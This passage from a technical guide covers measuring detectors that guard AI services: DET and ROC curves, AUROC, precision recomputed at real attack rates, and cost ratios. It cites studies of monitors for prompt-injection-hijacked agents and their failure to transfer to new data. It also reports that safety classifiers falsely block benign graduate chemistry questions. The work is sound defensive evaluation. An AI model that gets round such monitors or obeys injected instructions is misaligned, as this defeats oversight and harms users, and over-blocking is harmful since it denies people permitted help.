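| D | 5% | 5 mm | 74 mm | −1.64 | 3% | −1.88 |

A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the plot needs a left limit. With n benign test items, there is little point in drawing the curve much further left than 3/n, the limit from the rule of three. Straight lines become curves on this axis, so it is better to calculate the hull from the numbers than to judge it by eye.

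The vertical axis has the same problem near the top, where a TPR of 0.97 looks much like one of 0.997, although the second detector misses a tenth as many attacks. Martin, Doddington and colleagues (1997) found that the ROC curves of good speaker and language recognition systems bunched together in the top-left corner. In *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*, they addressed the problem on both axes with the detection error trade-off (DET) plot, which has the FPR on one axis and the miss rate on the other, so better detectors are nearer the bottom left. Both axes use normal deviates, which place each rate at the point on a standard normal distribution that has that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% is at 0, 1% at −2.33, and 0.1% at −3.09.

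If benign scores and attack scores both follow normal distributions, the DET curve is a straight line, and if the two distributions also have the same standard deviation, its slope is −1. The invented detector comes close to this, since its FPR deviate rises by 2.07 from A to D while its miss-rate deviate falls by 2.13. At each point, the two deviates add up to about −3.5, so the detector behaves as if attacks scored about 3.5 standard deviations higher than benign requests on average. For a detector that guesses, this gap would be zero.

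A straight line on a DET plot shows that some rescaling of the scores would make both distributions normal. Martin and colleagues describe it as visual confirmation that the underlying scores are normal, which is a little too strong, because a DET plot contains the same information as the ROC curve, and stretching the score scale doesn't change that curve. A sharp bend in the line is also useful, because it often points to a mixture, such as one family of attacks that the detector catches easily and another that it mostly misses.

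Their practice of marking two points on each curve is worth copying. One is where the system's builders set the threshold, and the other is where a chosen weighted sum of the two error rates is lowest. A wide gap between them shows that the builders chose the threshold badly for those weights. Their axis limits do not suit rare attacks, because they "somewhat arbitrarily" stopped at error rates of 0.05%, which would leave out point A. *Representation of DET Curve with Confidence Intervals* (García-Ródenas, Franco and colleagues, 2026) provides an R package that draws both ROC and DET curves.

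### AUROC and partial area

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The ten-item example has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one attack and one benign item. The top three attacks each outscore all five benign items, which gives 15. The attack at 0.66 outscores three, ties with one and scores below one, which adds 3.5 because a tie counts as half. The attack at 0.40 outscores two, bringing the total to 20.5 out of 25, or 0.82. The area under the plotted curve is also 0.82, because the height of the curve at each benign item is the share of attacks that outscore it, and the area is the average of those heights.

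When a curve has only a few points, the trapezoid rule gives the area by multiplying each segment's width by the average of the heights at its two ends, then adding the results. For the invented detector, the segment from D to (1, 1) contributes 0.95 × 0.985 = 0.936. The segment from C to D adds 0.037, the one from B to C adds 0.007, and everything to the left of B adds about 0.0005. The AUROC is 0.981, and 95% of it lies at FPRs above 5%.

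Any good detector would have roughly that proportion of its area there, since 95% of the width is there. But the rest of the curve can have little effect on the AUROC, even where it matters to the service. Suppose a different detector caught no attacks until its FPR reached 1%, and matched the invented one from then on. Its AUROC would be 0.973, a drop of less than 0.01, but the service could not use it at A or B.

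The area also depends on guesswork about thresholds that the service will never use. The trapezoid rule draws a straight line from D to (1, 1). A smooth curve based on two equally wide normal distributions, 3.55 standard deviations apart, passes close to all four points and has an AUROC of 0.994. So two analysts could report 0.981 and 0.994 for practically the same detector at every FPR up to 5%. (Whether anyone should rank detectors by AUROC is a question for the section on reporting.)

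Partial area counts only the part of the curve up to a chosen FPR limit, f. Dividing it by f gives the average TPR over that range:

partial area up to f, divided by f = (1/f) × ∫ TPR d(FPR), from 0 to f

For the invented detector, the partial area is 0.77 with a limit of 1% and 0.52 with a limit of 0.1%. The detector that caught nothing below an FPR of 1% would score zero on both. Some software rescales the partial area so that guessing scores 0.5, which turns the 0.77 into 0.89, so a reported partial area means little without its limit and scaling. The partial area is still an average over evenly spaced FPRs. With a limit of 1%, nine tenths of the range lies to the right of point B, so a team that intends to run at B should pick a lower limit.

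### Bands of uncertainty

An ROC curve is estimated from a sample, so another sample would give a slightly different curve. Vertical intervals show the uncertainty in the TPR at a given FPR, and horizontal intervals show it in the FPR at a given TPR. For a threshold fixed in advance, the binomial intervals for the two error rates give both the vertical and horizontal intervals, since the attacks and the benign items are separate samples.

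With 52 attacks and 10,000 benign items, as in the auto-mode tests, the TPR at point C is uncertain by many percentage points, but the 95% Wilson interval for its FPR runs only from 0.8% to 1.2%. At point A, where the test would produce about one false positive, the interval for the FPR runs from 0.002% to 0.06%. That range is thinner than a printed line on the linear plot but 30 mm wide on the logarithmic one, which shows much more fairly how little we can learn about point A from the test.

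Many reports instead fix the FPR and give a figure such as "TPR at 0.1% FPR". The benign test items then determine the threshold, and any error in the threshold causes an error in the TPR. Between A and B, where the slope is 333, a shift of 0.03 percentage points in the FPR moves the TPR by 10 points. An interval for the TPR based only on the number of attacks omits this source of error, so it is too narrow.

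The bootstrap accounts for both kinds of error. The tester samples a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then plots the ROC curve again, repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and at each FPR takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the TPRs. It makes sense to resample attacks and benign items separately, because the tester chose how many of each to collect. It also makes sense to resample each family of near-identical jailbreaks as a unit.

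Macskassy, Provost and Rosset (2005), in *Pointwise ROC Confidence Bounds*, tested how often such intervals contain the true value. They simulated normally distributed scores, so that they knew the true curve, and built 1,000 nominal 90% intervals for each setting. Vertical bootstrap intervals came close to 90% coverage with 10,000 items but were far too narrow in small samples. Even the better methods became unreliable towards the ends of the curve. These results are discouraging for rare attacks, because A, B and C are all at one end, and because half of the simulated items were positives, which is far more than most security test sets contain. The bootstrap can fail at that end because if no benign item in the test set scores above a threshold, none will in any resample, and the estimated FPR will always be zero. The rule of three gives a more realistic upper limit on the FPR in that case.

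A band made by joining the 95% intervals for each FPR will miss some part of the true curve more than 5% of the time, because each interval has its own chance of missing. *ROC Confidence Bands*, by Macskassy, Provost and Rosset, compares three methods for making a band for the whole curve. The best one shifts the entire curve up and to the left, then down and to the right, far enough that the desired share of bootstrap curves fits completely inside. Because this band has the same width everywhere, one wide enough for the middle of the curve can easily be too wide to be useful at FPRs below 1%. A team that already has a threshold in mind is better off with intervals at that point.

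All these intervals estimate where the true curve lies. The next test will have its own sampling error, so Macskassy and colleagues widen the band by a factor of √2, about 1.4, to predict the curve from a future sample of the same size. This correction assumes the future sample comes from the same traffic.

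## Drawing the precision-recall curve at the real attack rate

A detector's ROC curve is the same whether attacks are half of the traffic or one item in 10,000. This makes it easy to reuse across services, but it doesn't show how many of a service's flags will be real. The precision-recall curve shows this directly by plotting precision on the vertical axis against recall on the horizontal axis. It is computed from the same threshold sweep as the ROC curve, plus the base rate.

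### From the sweep to the curve

The ten items from the previous section, half of them attacks, give these points (recall is the TPR under another name):

| Threshold | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

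Precision mostly falls as the threshold is lowered, but it rises from 0.57 to 0.63 at a threshold of 0.40, because the only new item flagged there is an attack. Lowering the threshold raises precision whenever the newly flagged items contain a larger share of attacks than the items already flagged. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the precision-recall curve, which can rise and fall, with the ROC curve, which never turns down. The zigzags are worst at the left end, where precision may be calculated from only two or three items. If the ROC curve is concave, each new band of scores contains no larger a share of attacks than the one before, so precision never rises as the threshold is lowered.

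A detector that scores items at random has, on average, a precision equal to the base rate at every threshold, so its curve is a horizontal line. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that this baseline depends on the class balance. It is 0.5 when the two classes are equal in size and 0.09 when there are ten benign items for each attack. On the invented service it is 0.0001. Point C's precision of 0.009 is low, but it is 89 times this baseline.

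Even the worst possible detector, which scores every benign item above every attack, has some area under its curve. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, showed that this minimum depends only on the base rate:

minimum area = 1 + (1 − π) × ln(1 − π) / π

The minimum possible area under the precision-recall curve is 0.005 when 1% of the items are attacks and 0.31 when half are. A team that starts with 1% attacks and discards benign items until its test set is balanced therefore raises this minimum by about 0.3 without changing the detector.

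Davis and Goadrich (2006) proved in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that, at a fixed base rate, points on the two curves correspond one to one, except at zero recall, where precision doesn't determine the number of false positives. They also proved that one detector dominates another on the precision-recall plot exactly when it does on the ROC plot. So the precision-recall curve adds no information to the ROC curve and the base rate, but it makes some of that information much easier to see.

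To get the best achievable precision-recall curve, the tester finds the hull on the ROC plot and converts its points to precision and recall. Drawing a hull directly over the precision-recall points would not work, and *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) notes that concavity isn't a desirable property of precision-recall curves.

When two ROC curves cross, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) can rank them in opposite orders. In an example by Davis and Goadrich with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one curve has an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038, while the other has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. Researchers disagree about which area to trust more, and the section on reporting covers that dispute.

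### Joining the points

On the ROC plot, a random mixture of two thresholds moves along a straight line. On the precision-recall plot it moves along a curve, because the number of flagged items, which is the denominator of precision, changes too. The tester has to interpolate the counts first and then divide. Between points A and B, with x more attacks flagged than at A,

precision = (TP_A + x) / (TP_A + x + FP_A + s·x), where s = (FP_B − FP_A) / (TP_B − TP_A)

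TP and FP are the numbers of attacks and benign items flagged, and s is the number of extra false blocks for each extra attack caught. Between points A and B on the invented service, s is 900/30, or 30. Halfway from A to B, the system flags 55 attacks and 550 benign requests on average, so precision is 55/605, or 0.09. A straight line between the two points on the precision-recall plot would give 0.18, about twice the true value.

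The error can be much larger when the points are far apart. Davis and Goadrich give an example from a dataset with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, where the curve has a single measured point at a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Connecting that point to the ends of the plot with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.50, but the correct area is 0.031.

Average precision avoids the problem by using steps instead of lines. It multiplies the precision at each threshold by the increase in recall since the previous threshold, and adds the results. The documentation for *average_precision_score* in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, gives this formula and warns that the area under straight lines "can be too optimistic". For the invented detector, using its four thresholds and the point where it flags everything, average precision is 0.136 and correct interpolation gives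 0.151. Straight lines that begin at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1 give 0.318.

Some published software joins the points on the curve with straight lines. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten popular tools on one classifier of blood cells and got six different values for the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), from 0.416 to 0.684. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, some of the tools ranked one team first out of 13 and others ranked it last. The tools differed in how they joined points, handled ties and started the curve, and a few had bugs. Straight lines are especially misleading when many scores are tied, as they are with a detector that rates suspicion from 1 to 10. Anyone who publishes an AUPRC should name the program, its version and the method.

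### Recomputing precision at the real base rate

Most software calculates precision from the counts in the test set, so it draws the curve for the test set's base rate. Testers have to recompute the precision at each threshold using the real base rate, and they often skip this step.

One way is to put each threshold's TPR and FPR into the precision formula from the first section. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give an equivalent version that works from the test counts. If attacks are a share π of the test set and a share π₀ of real traffic,

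precision at π₀ = TP / (TP + k·FP), where k = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − π₀) / π₀]

Suppose the invented detector's test set has 1,000 attacks and 10,000 benign requests. At point C the detector flags 900 attacks and 100 benign requests, so its precision on the test set is 0.90. The service gets 9,999 benign requests for each attack, compared with ten in the test set, so k is about 1,000. Each false positive in the test therefore counts about 1,000 times, and precision in the service is 900 / (900 + 99,990), or about 0.009.

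The next table gives the detector's precision at three base rates. The last two columns are for the service's real traffic, a million requests a day with 100 attacks.

| Operating point | Recall | Precision, 50% attacks | Precision, 1% attacks | Precision, 0.01% attacks | Flags a day | False blocks per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.9998 | 0.976 | 0.286 | 140 | 2.5 |
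| B | 0.70 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.065 | 1,070 | 14 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.989 | 0.476 | 0.009 | 10,089 | 111 |
| D | 0.97 | 0.951 | 0.164 | 0.002 | 50,092 | 515 |
| Flag everything | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 9,999 |

At 50% attacks, the curve runs along the top of the plot and drops only at the far right, so the detector looks nearly perfect. At 1%, the curve starts to fall after point A. At 0.01%, it starts at a precision of 0.29, and C and D are almost on the bottom axis, so a logarithmic precision axis helps.

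The number of flags per day is often easier to plan around than precision. It equals N × [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR], where N is the number of items per day. When attacks are this rare, nearly all of the flags come from the second term, which counts false positives. If reviewers can check a total of 200 flags a day, point A is the only one of the four points they can keep up with.

The base rate can also change which threshold looks best. Many teams choose the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. That threshold would be D on a balanced test set, with an F1 of 0.96, but B at 1% attacks and A at 0.01%. Shire and Kim tuned their prompt-injection detectors' thresholds by F1 on validation data. The better detector had an AUPRC of 0.9985 on their test, but its precision fell to 0.070 at 999 benign inputs per injection. Brabec and colleagues show that changing the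 base rate can also reverse the ranking of two detectors by F1 or AUPRC, and warn that authors could pick whichever base rate favours their own method.

Two studies have checked recomputed precision against tests at the new base rate. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, trained a simple classifier on simulated data and measured its curve on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives. He used that curve to predict the one for 500 positives and 5,000 negatives, and his prediction agreed well with the curve measured at that ratio. Siblini and colleagues compared their formula with the average of 1,000 random subsamples of a credit-card fraud dataset and found very close results.

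These checks are also a reason not to subsample at all. A tester with 10,000 benign items and 52 attacks would have to throw away 51 of the attacks to match a rate of one attack in 10,000. Brabec and colleagues recommend building the test set to measure TPR and FPR as precisely as possible, and reject the common advice to match it to the real class balance.

Errors in TPR and FPR both affect precision. Brabec and colleagues prove that, at any base rate, the error in precision is at most the larger of the relative errors in TPR and FPR, provided both are below 100%. At the strictest thresholds, the relative error in FPR can easily exceed 100%. With 10,000 benign test items, the 95% interval for point A's FPR is so wide that precision on the service could be anywhere from about 7% to nearly 70%, even if point A's TPR were known exactly.

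Average precision needs the same correction. Its prevalence-weighted form, which Siblini and colleagues call calibrated, is

average precision at π₀ = Σ (TPR_k − TPR_{k−1}) × precision_k at π₀

where k runs through the thresholds from strictest to loosest. For the invented detector it is 0.98 at 50% attacks, 0.76 at 1% and 0.14 at 0.01%. In scikit-learn, a tester can get it by giving each benign item a weight of k from the earlier count formula (not the k that numbers the thresholds here) and each attack a weight of 1.

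Siblini and colleagues suggest setting π₀ before deployment to the lowest attack rate anyone expects, to see the worst case. Setting it to 0.5 by convention is a bad idea. On four datasets with under 1% positives, they found that metrics calibrated to π₀ = 0.5 ranked models more like AUROC than like the original precision-based metrics. After deployment, keeping π₀ fixed helps show whether the detector has got worse or there were fewer attacks that week, since either can lower ordinary precision.

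If the real rate is uncertain, the tester can draw curves for several plausible rates on one plot, as *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) recommends. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against people who impersonate others with AI-generated media, also recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of rates. It adds that checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are more common, can raise the effective base rate and therefore precision. But attacks on other decisions then go unchecked, and the tester must count them as missed when calculating recall.

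### A test on hijacked agents

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) provide the most direct evidence on AI agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They studied detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls after a session and flag it for an analyst if a prompt injection seems to have hijacked the agent.

They first audited eleven evaluations of such detectors or similar ones for anomalous behaviour. In the test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the items. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a measure that covered all thresholds. The audit was not a systematic review, but any missed studies would probably not change these findings much.

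Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions. The test pool had 831 hijacked sessions and 825 others, including 225 hard negatives. For most detectors, they set the threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, then calculated precision as if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
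|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 | 294 |
| Behaviour and tools used | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 203 |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 58 |
| Words in the session | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0 | 1.000 (at least 0.771) | 15 |
| Released monitor, Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 | 233 |
| Released monitor, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 | 324 |

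The detector in the second row has a respectable AUROC of 0.879. On the test pool, where half the sessions are attacks, its recall and FPR imply a precision of 0.80. With the same recall and FPR, precision falls to 0.076 at a 2% attack rate. Out of 1,000 sessions, 20 would be hijacked and the detector would raise 203 alerts. About 15 of those alerts would be real, with 12.2 false alerts for each true one. At a 0.1% attack rate, precision would be 0.0040.

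An earlier version of the study discarded attacks to reach the 2% rate. This gave an interval for the same detector's average precision that was 2.46 times as wide as the one from weighting.

Precision also depended on the mix of benign sessions. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. That is a factor of three, whereas raising the attack rate from 1% to 10%, the range Abbasi and colleagues studied, changes precision by a factor of about eight. Their conclusion that precision depends as much on the benign mix as on the attack rate therefore seems too strong, but their advice to state the mix beside every precision figure is sound.

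The near-perfect detector in the fourth row was recognising how the AgentDrift data had been generated. The token "2026", for instance, appeared in 74% of benign training sessions and under 5% of hijacked ones. Abbasi and colleagues tested the same detector on runs they had recorded of five commercial models on the AgentDojo benchmark. Its AUROC was 0.520, about the same as guessing, and none of the other detectors they had trained on AgentDrift did better. Reweighting can't correct for this, because it adjusts the proportions of attacks and benign items but assumes that the detector's TPR and FPR stay the same on the new traffic.

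The released monitor, AlignmentCheck from Meta's LlamaFirewall, did carry over. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. Running on Llama 3.3, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. Its built-in decision rule flagged 90% of the hijacked runs and 17.3% of the benign ones, so at a 2% attack rate its precision would be only 0.096. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of the hijacked runs and 3.8% of the benign ones, for a precision of 0.320 at the same attack rate. That is much better, but the estimate rests on about 15 false positives in 392 benign runs, and its 95% interval is 0.203 to 0.591. On AgentDrift, the Claude version did worse than the Llama version.

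These results come from one synthetic benchmark and one set of recorded runs, in which a single model, GPT-4o, produced 81% of the hijacked runs. No attackers adapted to the detectors. Apart from the monitor, the detectors were Abbasi and colleagues' own, including a rebuilt version of a published design, so the results don't show how the eleven audited detectors would perform. Meta may also have refined the monitor's prompt with AgentDojo in mind. Nobody knows the real rate of successful hijacks, and the lower end of the 1% to 10% range reflects the size of the test pool, not a measurement of traffic. If the real rate is below 1%, precision at these thresholds would be even lower.

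### True negatives and costs

Neither precision nor recall counts true negatives, the benign items that the system lets through. Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, describe precision-recall analysis as common where true negatives add no value. Web search is an example, since users don't care how many irrelevant pages the search engine left out. For a filter in front of a chatbot, though, true negatives do have value, because each one lets a user get an answer.

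Two services can therefore share a point on the precision-recall plot and block very different numbers of benign requests. With a million requests a day and 1% attacks, point C has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.476, and the service blocks 9,900 benign requests a day. Another service of the same size, with 0.01% attacks and a much better detector, could have the same recall and precision while blocking only 99. Readers need the base rate as well as the curve to tell these services apart.

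The curve also leaves out costs. Moving from A to B on the invented service stops 30 more attacks a day and blocks 900 more benign requests. F1 is higher at A and recall is higher at B, but neither measure depends on what those attacks and false blocks cost.

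## Putting costs on missed attacks and false blocks

Whether the invented service should move from point A to point B depends on C_miss, the cost of one missed attack, and C_block, the cost of one false block. The cost ratio is C_miss divided by C_block, so at a ratio of 1,000, one missed attack costs as much as 1,000 false blocks. Only the ratio matters for choosing a threshold, because doubling both costs doubles the expected cost at every threshold and leaves the best threshold unchanged.

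In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues divide the costs into damage, response and operation. Damage is what an attack does if nothing stops it, response is the cost of acting on an alarm, and operation is the cost of watching traffic. In their model, the cost of a missed attack is the damage it does. A caught attack costs the response plus any damage done before the response, and a false alarm costs the response plus a penalty for disrupting a legitimate user.

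Operating costs barely depend on the threshold, because the detector has to score every item anyway. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their system, the predecessor of the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added 23.7% to the computing cost of running Claude. Anthropic would pay about that much at any threshold, so the figure helps in deciding whether to run the classifiers but not in choosing a threshold.

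Response costs affect the choice of threshold because C_miss should be the cost of missing an attack minus any cost of catching it. In the relative units that Lee and colleagues use, an attacker who remotely takes full control of a machine does 100 units of damage, and responding costs 60. Missing that attack is therefore only 40 units worse than catching it before it does any harm. Scanning a network for weak points does 2 units of damage but costs at least 5 to respond to, so they would only log it. In their tests, responding only when the damage exceeded the response cost lowered the total cost by about 9%, in the same assumed units.

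### What a missed attack costs

A filter that simply blocks a request has almost no response cost, so C_miss is practically the whole expected loss:

C_miss = s × (D − V + K)

Here s is the chance that an attack succeeds once it is past the detector, D is the damage if it does, V is what later defences recover on average, and K is the cost of cleaning up.

Suppose the example service makes payments for small businesses, and a successful attack sends $20,000 to a thief. The bank recovers $12,000 on average, and staff spend $2,000 worth of time on each case, so the average loss per successful attack is $10,000. If 5% of missed attacks succeed, C_miss is $500.

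The most uncertain number is usually s. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation of Claude Code, prompt injections succeeded 0.09% of the time with auto mode's checks switched off. With that success rate and the same damage, C_miss would be $9. But that rate covers all attempts, while s is the success rate of only the attacks that the detector misses. If the attackers who know how to get past a detector are also better at fooling the model, s is higher than the rate for all attempts.

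Damage depends on the target as well as the attack. Lee and colleagues multiply a base figure for each type of attack by the importance of the machine, from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. A denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable, does 30 units of damage to the workstation and 150 to the firewall. For a chatbot, the comparable factor is the data and tools the model can reach. The type of attack can matter even more. In *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues suggest that missing ransomware may cost several orders of magnitude more than an analyst's time on a false alarm, while for port scanning the two costs may be similar.

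When one detector looks for several kinds of attack, C_miss is the average cost of the attacks it misses, not of all attacks. Suppose half the attacks are payment frauds that cost $500 each and half are harmless pranks that cost nothing. C_miss is $250 if the detector misses both kinds equally often, but $450 if nine in ten of the missed attacks are frauds. Because the mix of missed attacks can change with the threshold, setting a separate cost for each kind of attack is safer.

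A fixed cost per missed attack also implies that total damage grows in proportion to the number of missed attacks. That is reasonable for payment fraud, but less so for chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues argue that an untrained person trying to make one would need detailed, correct answers to most of a long series of questions. One harmful answer that the detector misses does little damage, but a jailbreak that works on nearly every question could do a great deal. For threats like this, it makes more sense to assign a cost to a successful campaign than to a single request.

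### What a false block costs

Blocking a harmless request wastes a little of the user's time, and leads a few users to contact support or stop using the service. Suppose that on the invented service, the average user loses a minute, worth $0.25. One in 100 contacts support, at $10 a time, which adds $0.10. One in 1,000 leaves, which loses the service $150 in future profit and adds $0.15. C_block is then $0.50, and the cost ratio is 1,000.

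The user loses the minute, so a company that counted only its own losses would put C_block at $0.25 and get a ratio of 2,000, which would justify blocking more people. The money stolen in a missed attack may likewise belong to the customer. Whoever sets the costs should decide whose losses count and apply that decision to both missed attacks and false blocks.

Human review can change the ratio a lot. If a reviewer checks every flag afterwards at $5 each, C_block rises to $5.50. Reviewing a flagged attack also costs $5, which reduces the saving from catching it, so C_miss falls to $495. The ratio drops from 1,000 to 90.

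Lee and colleagues suggest that when a system cuts off a legitimate connection, the penalty can be set to the damage of a denial-of-service attack on the same machine, since in both cases a legitimate user can't get access. The base damage for such an attack is 30 units, and responding to a suspected password-guessing attack costs 20, so a false alarm for password guessing would cost 50. A real password-guessing attack also does 50 units of damage, so the ratio of missed-attack cost to false-alarm cost is 1, before allowing for the cost of responding to real attacks. This ratio seems much too low for most services, because a denial-of-service attack can shut out everyone, while a false block shuts out one person, often briefly.

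### Who gets blocked

When Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. They also tested 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The model itself refused 3.6% of these, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Some of those blocks may have been correct, since the conversations were chosen for being about chemistry and not specifically for being harmless.

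The differences were larger still on exam questions. The FPR was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and college subjects, but 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. The classifiers were meant to block only information about chemical weapons. Few people type exam questions into a chatbot, so 26% is probably not the rate working chemists would see, but it is a strong sign that they would be blocked far more often than other users.

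The average FPR can hide this almost completely. Suppose that one in 1,000 benign requests to the invented service is a graduate-level chemistry question, and that the detector at point B blocks 26% of them. These questions would account for 260 of the 1,000 false blocks a day, with the overall FPR still at 0.1%. A chemist who asked 20 of them would be blocked about five times on average, and almost certainly at least once if the errors were independent.

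Repeated false blocks also raise C_block, because someone who is blocked five times is more likely to leave than someone who is blocked once. If falsely blocking a chemist costs $5 and falsely blocking anyone else costs $0.50, the average at point B is $1.67, and the cost ratio falls from 1,000 to about 300. This average should weight each group by its share of the false blocks. Weighting by share of traffic would leave C_block at about $0.50.

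Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible within three limits on false positives, none specific to chemistry. They found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the chemistry questions while stopping the same share of attacks, so the problem may shrink as classifiers improve. The later system's flag rate of 0.05% is again an average over all traffic, so we can't tell from it how often chemists get blocked.

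### Asking for a ratio when there are no prices

Many attacks can't be given a sensible cost in dollars. Lee and colleagues recommend using relative costs instead, citing earlier work on risk analysis which found that attempts to quantify everything usually mislead. Marwah and colleagues let each organisation choose the ratio between the two costs. They demonstrate their method with ratios of 0.1, 1 and 10, which they say are only illustrations.

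You can estimate the cost ratio C_miss/C_block by asking how many harmless requests you would be willing to block, at most, to stop one more attack. Stopping the attack avoids a cost of C_miss, and blocking n harmless requests adds a cost of n × C_block. If n is the most you would accept, the two costs are equal, so n is the cost ratio.

Few people can answer with a single number, but most can rule out extremes. On the invented service, nearly everyone would accept one false block to stop an attempted payment fraud, and nobody would block all million requests. The interviewer can then try 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and note where the person starts to hesitate and where they refuse. If someone readily accepts 100 but refuses 10,000, the interviewer should record that range as given. If a later calculation needs one number, the geometric mean (1,000) is better than the ordinary average (5,050)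 because the uncertainty is in factors of ten.

The question has to specify whether "attack" means an attempt or a success. People tend to picture a successful attack, but the 100 attacks a day on the invented service are attempts. If someone would accept 20,000 false blocks to prevent one successful fraud, and 5% of missed attempts succeed, their ratio per missed attempt is 20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000. The question should also describe the person being blocked, because a false block does more harm to a customer who can't pay staff on Friday than to one who has to rephrase a question about opening hours.

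Asking the question in reverse also helps: how many more attacks would you let through to spare 10,000 people a false block? Someone whose first answer gave a ratio of 1,000 should say ten. If they say two, which implies a ratio of 5,000, it is better to record both answers than to persuade them to change one. The head of security and the head of customer support will probably disagree too, and averaging their answers would hide a disagreement that someone ought to settle.

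Lee and colleagues also infer costs from decisions an organisation has already made. They put the damage from a network probe at 2. If an organisation has decided not to respond to probes, responding must cost more than 2 on the same scale, and they suggest 20. The other response costs are set relative to that one. A chatbot company could similarly start with attacks it would rather miss than block a single customer, such as attempts to get a rude poem, for which the ratio of the cost of a missed attack to the cost of a false block is below 1.

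These costs should be estimated before anyone sees the detector's curves, because someone who has seen them may pick a comfortable-looking threshold and then find a ratio to justify it. Prices are as uncertain as interview answers. If s in the payment example could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, C_miss is between $100 and $2,000. If four or five in 1,000 blocked users leave instead of one, C_block is about $1, and if nobody leaves or contacts support, it is $0.25. The ratio of C_miss to C_block could then be anywhere from 100 to 8,000.

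### The weights for Google's Gemini probes

Companies seldom publish the costs behind their thresholds. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind publish something close to them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which gives the weights they put on different error rates. Their probes are small classifiers that read Gemini's internal signals to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on the data used for setting thresholds. The weights are 50 for the FPR on ordinary traffic, 5 for the miss rate, and 2 for the FPR on hard negatives, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

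It would be easy to conclude that Google considers a false block ten times as bad as a missed attack. But the weights multiply rates, not counts. On the invented service, one percentage point of FPR is 9,999 false blocks a day, while one percentage point of miss rate is a single attack. The weights therefore already include the base rate. Leaving hard negatives aside, the two quantities to compare are

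weighted error = [50 × FPR + 5 × (1 − TPR)] / 55

expected cost = (1 − π) × C_block × FPR + π × C_miss × (1 − TPR)

They rank thresholds in the same order if the two error rates carry the same relative weight in both:

π × C_miss / [(1 − π) × C_block] = 5/50

C_miss / C_block = (1 − π) / (10π)

At π = 0.0001, the cost ratio is about 1,000. Kramár and colleagues give neither a base rate nor a cost ratio, so the ratios below are derived from their weights and are not Google's figures. The last column uses an earlier version of the weights, in which misses had a weight of 1.

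| Base rate | Implied cost ratio, weights 50 and 5 | Implied cost ratio, weights 50 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 2,000 |

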